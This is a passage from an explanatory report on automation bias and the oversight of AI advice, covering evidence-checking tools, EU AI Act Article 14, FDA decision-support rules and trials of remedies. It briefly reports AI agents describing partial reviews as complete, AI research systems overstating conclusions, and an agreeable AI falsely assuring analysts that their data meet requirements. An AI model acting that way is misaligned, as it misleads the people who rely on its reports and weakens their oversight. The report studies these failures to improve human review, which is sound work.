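Using several models solves only part of this problem. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts in reviewing papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to point out the same limitations as each other, while the experts found different ones that complemented each other. Approval from three models may therefore be weaker evidence for a memo than approval from three experts.

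### The errors that content checks prevent

Fact-checking is still necessary because fabricated facts also mislead people, and sometimes do more damage than double counting. Shao gives the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a customer about fares for bereaved travelers and involved the airline in a legal case. Suppose the memo had also invented a failed inspection, which would have a likelihood ratio of 20 if it were real. An officer who counted the letter correctly but believed in the inspection would go from 18% to about 82%. A fact-check that removed the inspection would prevent a much larger error than the double counting it missed.

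Content checks can be very reliable when the claim is narrow and a good record exists. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a program that uses formal logic to test financial claims against companies' filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison methods accepted between 6 and 92. Shao points out that subtler fabrications, such as fake citations, are harder to filter out.

Readers should still interpret a pass narrowly. "All statements verified" is good evidence that the technician's letter exists and that the memo reports it accurately, but it adds no evidence that the supplier falsified its tests beyond whatever the letter provides.

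### Reviewing the strength of evidence

Developers can also build reviewers that judge whether a conclusion is too strong. The models in the study of cancer papers did this well, rating the strength of evidence much as the experts did. GPT-5 was slightly stricter than the experts, and two Gemini 2.5 models were slightly more generous.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper. It scores each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). In a test on 30 claims, these scores agreed substantially with the ratings of two human evaluators. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that labels a paper's claims as supported, unverified, questioned or flawed. When the evidence on both sides is equally strong, it lists both and leaves the decision to a person.

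Singha Roy and colleagues looked for smoothing, a fault closer to the memo's, in which a report draws a stronger conclusion from several sources than they warrant. One report claimed that combining three techniques would keep an AI model fast as it grew. Each technique had reduced computation in some settings, but none of the cited sources had tested all three together. Someone who checked each technique separately would have found support for all three.

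To detect smoothing, their system searches all the cited documents twice, once for evidence that supports a conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A model then groups the evidence by topic and scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Across seven AI research systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or higher, a level the researchers consider materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85% to 93%.

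The scores are only moderately reliable. When the model scored a conclusion 3 or higher, a human reviewer did the same 62% of the time. Two human reviewers gave exactly the same score in 58% of cases, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about how strong a conclusion the evidence allows.

The same study shows that a reviewer's instructions matter less if it lacks the evidence. The researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports with the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match claims to the evidence, or both:

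| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The percentages are the shares of conclusions that scored 3 or higher. Telling a model to be careful helped much more when it had access to the contents of the sources.

The system would probably still miss the supplier memo, because it begins by extracting a report's conclusions and the memo states none. Someone would have to supply the conclusion that a reader is likely to draw, such as "this supplier probably falsifies its tests", and ask whether the evidence justifies it. The reviewer would then need different information for each fault:

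| Fault | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| The memo presents one letter as three findings | The letter and a record of where each finding came from |
| The memo leaves out innocent explanations | The test rig's records and anything else that could explain the dates |
| The memo gives no base rate | How many similar suppliers falsify tests, and how often honest ones attract such letters |
| The reader has already counted the letter | What the reader knew and believed before opening the memo |

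A record of the AI's work would help with the first fault. The judge in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) receives an agent's report and a list of the files whose contents the agent saw. Without that list, the judge could not distinguish a full review from a partial one that the agent described as complete. A similar list for the memo would show that the AI had read only one letter.

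The base rate is harder to provide, because it comes from experience with many suppliers and may not appear in any file about this one. The reviewer would have to ask the officer about the last item.

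## Rules and working methods that address the reader

The supplier memo misleads only if the officer misreads it, so a safeguard can also target how the officer reads it. European lawmakers have required this kind of safeguard for some AI systems, and researchers have proposed or tested several working methods that might meet the requirement.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems while they are in use. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must build oversight measures into it, specify measures for the deployer (the organization that uses it), or do both. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

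- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it recommends;
- interrupt or stop it.

*EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) makes deployers responsible for the competence, training, authority and support of the people who oversee the system.

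Article 14 covers two groups of systems, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for both. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education and biometrics must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and AI built into products that already fall under safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so software that reads mammograms would typically belong to the second group. Machinery no longer belongs to this group, and under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

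The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities. The amendment also softened a broader duty on AI literacy. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. This change matters for general-purpose assistants that help with statistical reports or supplier memos, because Article 14 would not normally cover such uses.

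Knowing about automation bias does not prevent it. Skitka's students still missed unannounced events after learning about it, and the trained doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* still scored lower when the advice they received contained errors. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

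The wording also mentions only over-reliance. A system that made its users suspicious of all its output would help them remain aware of automation bias, even if they rejected a lot of sound advice.

Article 14 has one much more specific rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker independently catches 60% of false matches. Then 16% get past both, compared with 40% past a single checker. But if each checker also wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, requiring both to agree loses 19% of them. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

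### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, traces the present rule on its page *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) to a law of December 2016 that excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, software must meet four criteria. One is that it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Another, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that it is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

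The FDA issued guidance on these criteria in 2022. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the guidance imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law. The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the new guidance never specifically mentions AI.

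The revision relaxes oversight of software that offers only one recommendation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the FDA will generally not enforce its device rules against such software when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define. Someone has to judge that only one option is appropriate before the clinician sees it, and a clinician who sees a single option gets no reminder that others exist.

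Law firms describe the FDA's new position on automation bias differently. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the agency removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of whether software merely supports a professional. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says the agency still warns of automation bias, especially when time is short, and still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device. The two accounts can both be right if the FDA dropped these factors from the criterion about recommendations but kept them in the one about independent review.

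The independent-review criterion concerns what software is intended to let clinicians do, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians review the basis for its recommendations or that reviewing it helps them. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who could inspect an answer's citations still tended to accept wrong answers that looked well sourced.

### What a good test would measure

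Neither set of rules requires a trial of how people use the system, but one would be the best evidence that oversight works. The trial would have to include both right and wrong advice. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and its user accepts 90% of its answers without being able to tell which are wrong. The table compares this case with two imaginary remedies. One is a general warning that makes the user accept 80% of answers, and the other is a signal that tends to appear beside the wrong ones.

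| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 26 |
| General warning | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 |
| Signal beside likely errors | 10 of 20 | 6 of 80 | 16 |

A trial that used only wrong advice would show that the general warning reduced overreliance, but not that it increased the number of errors. The user would have made only 20 errors by accepting every answer. To improve on that, a remedy has to help the user tell good answers from bad ones.

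### Labels and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to tell people that an AI produced something. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how this affects professionals who are correcting a mistake. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

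When teachers saw a harsh mark, their own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. The second gap is about 14% larger than the first, but after adjusting for teachers' subjects and regions, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was lenient, the gaps were 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

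Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu found that the first physician trial lacked this kind of comparison, in which the same error is attributed to a person or a machine. For grades, the source mattered in one direction only. Teachers also corrected lenient marks less fully than harsh ones, whether a person or a machine had supposedly given them, so the label influenced them less than the direction of the error did.

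Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they thought the AI was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations. The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, and not detectable among the others. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates overlap, but the comparisons do not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology oversee AI better.

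Each teacher marked one exercise, and the checklist made the fair mark easy to work out. The suggested mark was also always wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI label makes teachers reject correct marks.

Other labels have had no detectable effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on public policy messages in a survey of 1,601 people. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and that most participants believed the label. Like the general disclaimers under chatbot answers, such labels do not help a reader judge whether a particular claim is sound.

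### Traffic lights for medical advice

Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific signal in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a "nudge", a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose.

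The nudge had two parts. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation also came with a confidence rating and a colored light. To produce these, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 how confident they were in the recommendation, and took the average. The registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* sets out the colors:

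| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The trial cannot show which part of the nudge was responsible because the same physicians saw both parts.

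The reported gain combines cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice, so the effect on each is unknown. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, scores would have risen by about 15 points when it was wrong. The average would be the same if scores rose by 20.2 points when the advice was wrong and fell by 5 when it was right, which could happen if red and orange lights made physicians doubt good recommendations.

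These possibilities have different consequences in ordinary practice, where far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong. In the second case, the nudge would do more good than harm only if at least one recommendation in five were wrong. If one in ten were wrong, the nudge would lower the average score by about 2.5 points. The researchers planned to compare the nudge's effect under each color of light, which would help show whether this happens.

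Planted errors may also make the lights look more reliable than they would be in a clinic. The researchers altered advice that a model had written, and other models may easily detect such changes. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the three rating models may share it and rate it highly, particularly since one of them is a version of ChatGPT. A fairer test would use ChatGPT's own errors, at the rate it normally makes them.

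### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach makes people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of this approach, though it was done before chatbots became common. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite it in support of their own proposal. The study tested three "cognitive forcing" designs with 199 participants. One design had people make their own decision first, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and the third showed the answer only on request. People relied on wrong advice less with these designs than when they were shown the answer with an explanation.

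Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not, so the people most inclined to avoid such thinking may have benefited least.

Many later experiments had participants answer before seeing the AI's answer, as the judge-advisor design requires, and they show that answering first only partly protects against deference. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study and analysts in the farm trial often abandoned their first answer when the AI disagreed. But these studies had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so participants might have deferred even more without committing to an answer.

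Everett and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to give their opinion before or after seeing the AI's, and those who gave theirs first scored lower. A first answer gives people something to defend, and when the AI is accurate, they will often be defending a mistake. These scores are averages, though, so committing first could still have helped on the cases the AI got wrong.

The method also takes time. Suppose a radiologist spends an extra minute on each of 100 scans writing down a reading before seeing the AI's, and the AI is wrong on five of them. If this prevents one error, it has taken 100 minutes to do so. If it also leads the radiologist to reject one correct answer, the number of errors has not changed. A department might reasonably reserve the method for trainees, who need the practice, and for types of scan on which its AI is known to be weak.

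### Agents that ask first or argue both sides

An AI agent could add the same step to a conversation by asking for the user's view before giving its own. In the farm trial, the agent usually gave its view first, and nobody worked with an agent that was told to ask. The analysts who volunteered an opinion are only a rough guide to the effect of asking, because they may have been unusually confident.

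Asking the user for their answer first could also bias the agent, as it seems to have done in Everett and colleagues' trial. A developer could avoid this by having the agent record its own answer before it sees the user's, and then show the two side by side.

Researchers have done more to test agents that argue both sides, but the results are inconclusive. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read both sides judged right and wrong answers slightly better than people who saw no explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues found no significant gain in overall accuracy.

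Two-sided advice can leave out useful information if the AI has good grounds for preferring one side. Suppose its answers to a yes-or-no question are right 90% of the time, and the user has no idea which answer is correct. A plain "yes" should make the user 90% sure, while two equally persuasive essays, one for each answer, would leave the user at 50%. The AI could avoid this by giving its probability along with the arguments, if that probability is well calibrated.

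This problem is much smaller for a judgement call, such as whether a cooperative should count every farm equally. The agent has no record of being right about what the board values, so the user loses little by not hearing its recommendation. The analyst would also learn that a choice exists, which the agent in the farm trial rarely made clear.

### The Analysis Contract

The remedies so far apply when someone is reading or discussing an AI's answer. Ashton proposes that, before asking an AI to estimate the effect of a program or policy, analysts complete a written "Analysis Contract" with three conditions.

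The first, the method-data contract, is a list of what the chosen method requires of the data. Each requirement is a stop, a flag or a branch. If the data fail a stop, the analyst must find other data, choose another method or present the result as a description rather than an effect. A flag calls for an extra analysis to test how much the problem matters, and a branch adds requirements for a particular design.

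The second condition is a data audit, in which the analyst checks the dataset against that list. This includes finding out who produced the data and how they processed it. For difference-in-differences, the most important check in Ashton's view is a plot of both groups' outcomes over time.

The third is the pre-commitment statement. The analyst chooses one main specification, writes down which findings would make the result untrustworthy, promises to disclose every specification tried, and states whether the team has a stake in the answer.

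The contract would have made the health plan's analysts record the weaknesses in their data and ask how each product line processed its claims. If nobody could tell them, they should have given the board a table of average costs and drawn no conclusions about savings.

The contract can still allow sensible choices. If the insurer's analyst had decided beforehand to exclude emergency imaging and had run only that specification, the p-value of 0.03 would have needed no correction for other attempts.

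Ashton says the contract has not been systematically field-tested, and her planned companion study will not test it. She warns that an agreeable AI may assure the analyst that the data meet the requirements, and that staff in organizations that reward good news may treat their commitments as negotiable once the results disappoint. She therefore wants someone the analyst doesn't control to check the work, from a colleague's spot check for routine analyses to an internal audit for the most consequential ones.

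In the farm trial, the agent argued for choices that differed from one analyst's detailed plan. A rule requiring analysts to report departures from the plan would at least have let the board see where they occurred.

### The Socratic Pause

Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a checkpoint for researchers who are about to rely on an AI's contribution. A researcher would pause when choosing a hypothesis, testing a method, turning a result into a claim or putting that claim in a paper, but not at every exchange. They also recommend a pause when several conclusions rest on one unchecked assumption, or when the work goes beyond the researcher's expertise.

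The initials of the five steps spell PAUSE. The compliance officer could apply them to the supplier memo as follows:

- Pin down the claim. The memo states no conclusion, so the officer writes one: "This supplier probably falsifies its safety tests."
- Ask and challenge. The officer asks what would weaken the claim, such as an innocent reason for the mismatched dates.
- Uncover assumptions and alternatives. The claim assumes that honest suppliers rarely attract such letters, which is untrue.
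- Scrutinise the evidence. The officer opens the sources and finds that all three findings come from one letter.
- Exercise judgement. The officer accepts, revises, rejects or defers the claim, and records why.

Here the officer would probably defer the claim until someone has compared the certificates with the test rig's records. Deferring is a recognized outcome with its own entry in the record, which must list what is still missing. That gives people a respectable way to say "I don't know", an answer that almost disappeared from the film quiz when AI advice was available.

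The method depends on the officer asking the right questions. An officer who does not know that honest suppliers attract these letters could complete all five steps and still be too confident. Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn that the steps could become a formality, especially if people ask the AI to justify its own proposal.

The paper that proposes PAUSE reports no test of the method but describes how to run one. Four groups of researchers would work on tasks with known flaws: one with the PAUSE steps, one with a generic checklist, one with a delay of the same length as PAUSE, and one with no restrictions. The delay group is useful because it would show whether the questions help or whether people just need more time. The study should also include sound AI contributions and count how many of them people reject or defer without good reason. Otherwise, a method that made researchers doubt everything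 would appear to succeed.

### Which remedies reduce one error without adding the other

Few researchers have reported how their remedy affects people's use of both correct and incorrect advice. The table includes the combination of payment and feedback that Shaw and Nave tested with logic puzzles.

| Remedy | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
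| Payment with immediate feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Rejected 42% of the time, up from 20% | Followed 92% of the time, up from 88% | Someone must know the right answers |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | Accepted less often, but possibly by chance | Accepted more often, but possibly by chance | More to read |
| Accuracy reminder and traffic lights | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Three more models must rate each answer |
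| Deciding first | Less overreliance in 2021 | Unclear; lower overall scores in one trial | Time and user approval |
| AI label on grades (Goulas and colleagues) | Harsh errors corrected less fully | Not tested | Possible side effects |
| Analysis Contract and Socratic Pause | Not tested | Not tested | Staff time |

Payment with feedback has the best evidence of improving both, but it is often impractical. A radiologist may learn months later whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and a board that extends a farm service never sees what would have happened if it had not. An organization can imitate feedback by mixing past cases with known outcomes into ordinary work and telling staff how they did. This would also give a deployer in the EU much better evidence of effective oversight than a certificate of training attendance.

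For questions with a right answer, the traffic lights are the most promising of the other remedies because they vary from case to case and so can indicate which advice is wrong, but they are only as reliable as the ratings behind them. For judgement calls, presenting arguments on both sides makes more sense, since no rating can establish what a client should value.

Some researchers doubt that people and AI should share a case. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information when the two overlapped. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a person or to the AI. A hospital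 that did this would avoid both overreliance and underreliance on individual scans, but it would need to know in advance which cases the AI handles better. Under Article 14, a European hospital would still need people who could recognize when the AI was failing and stop it.
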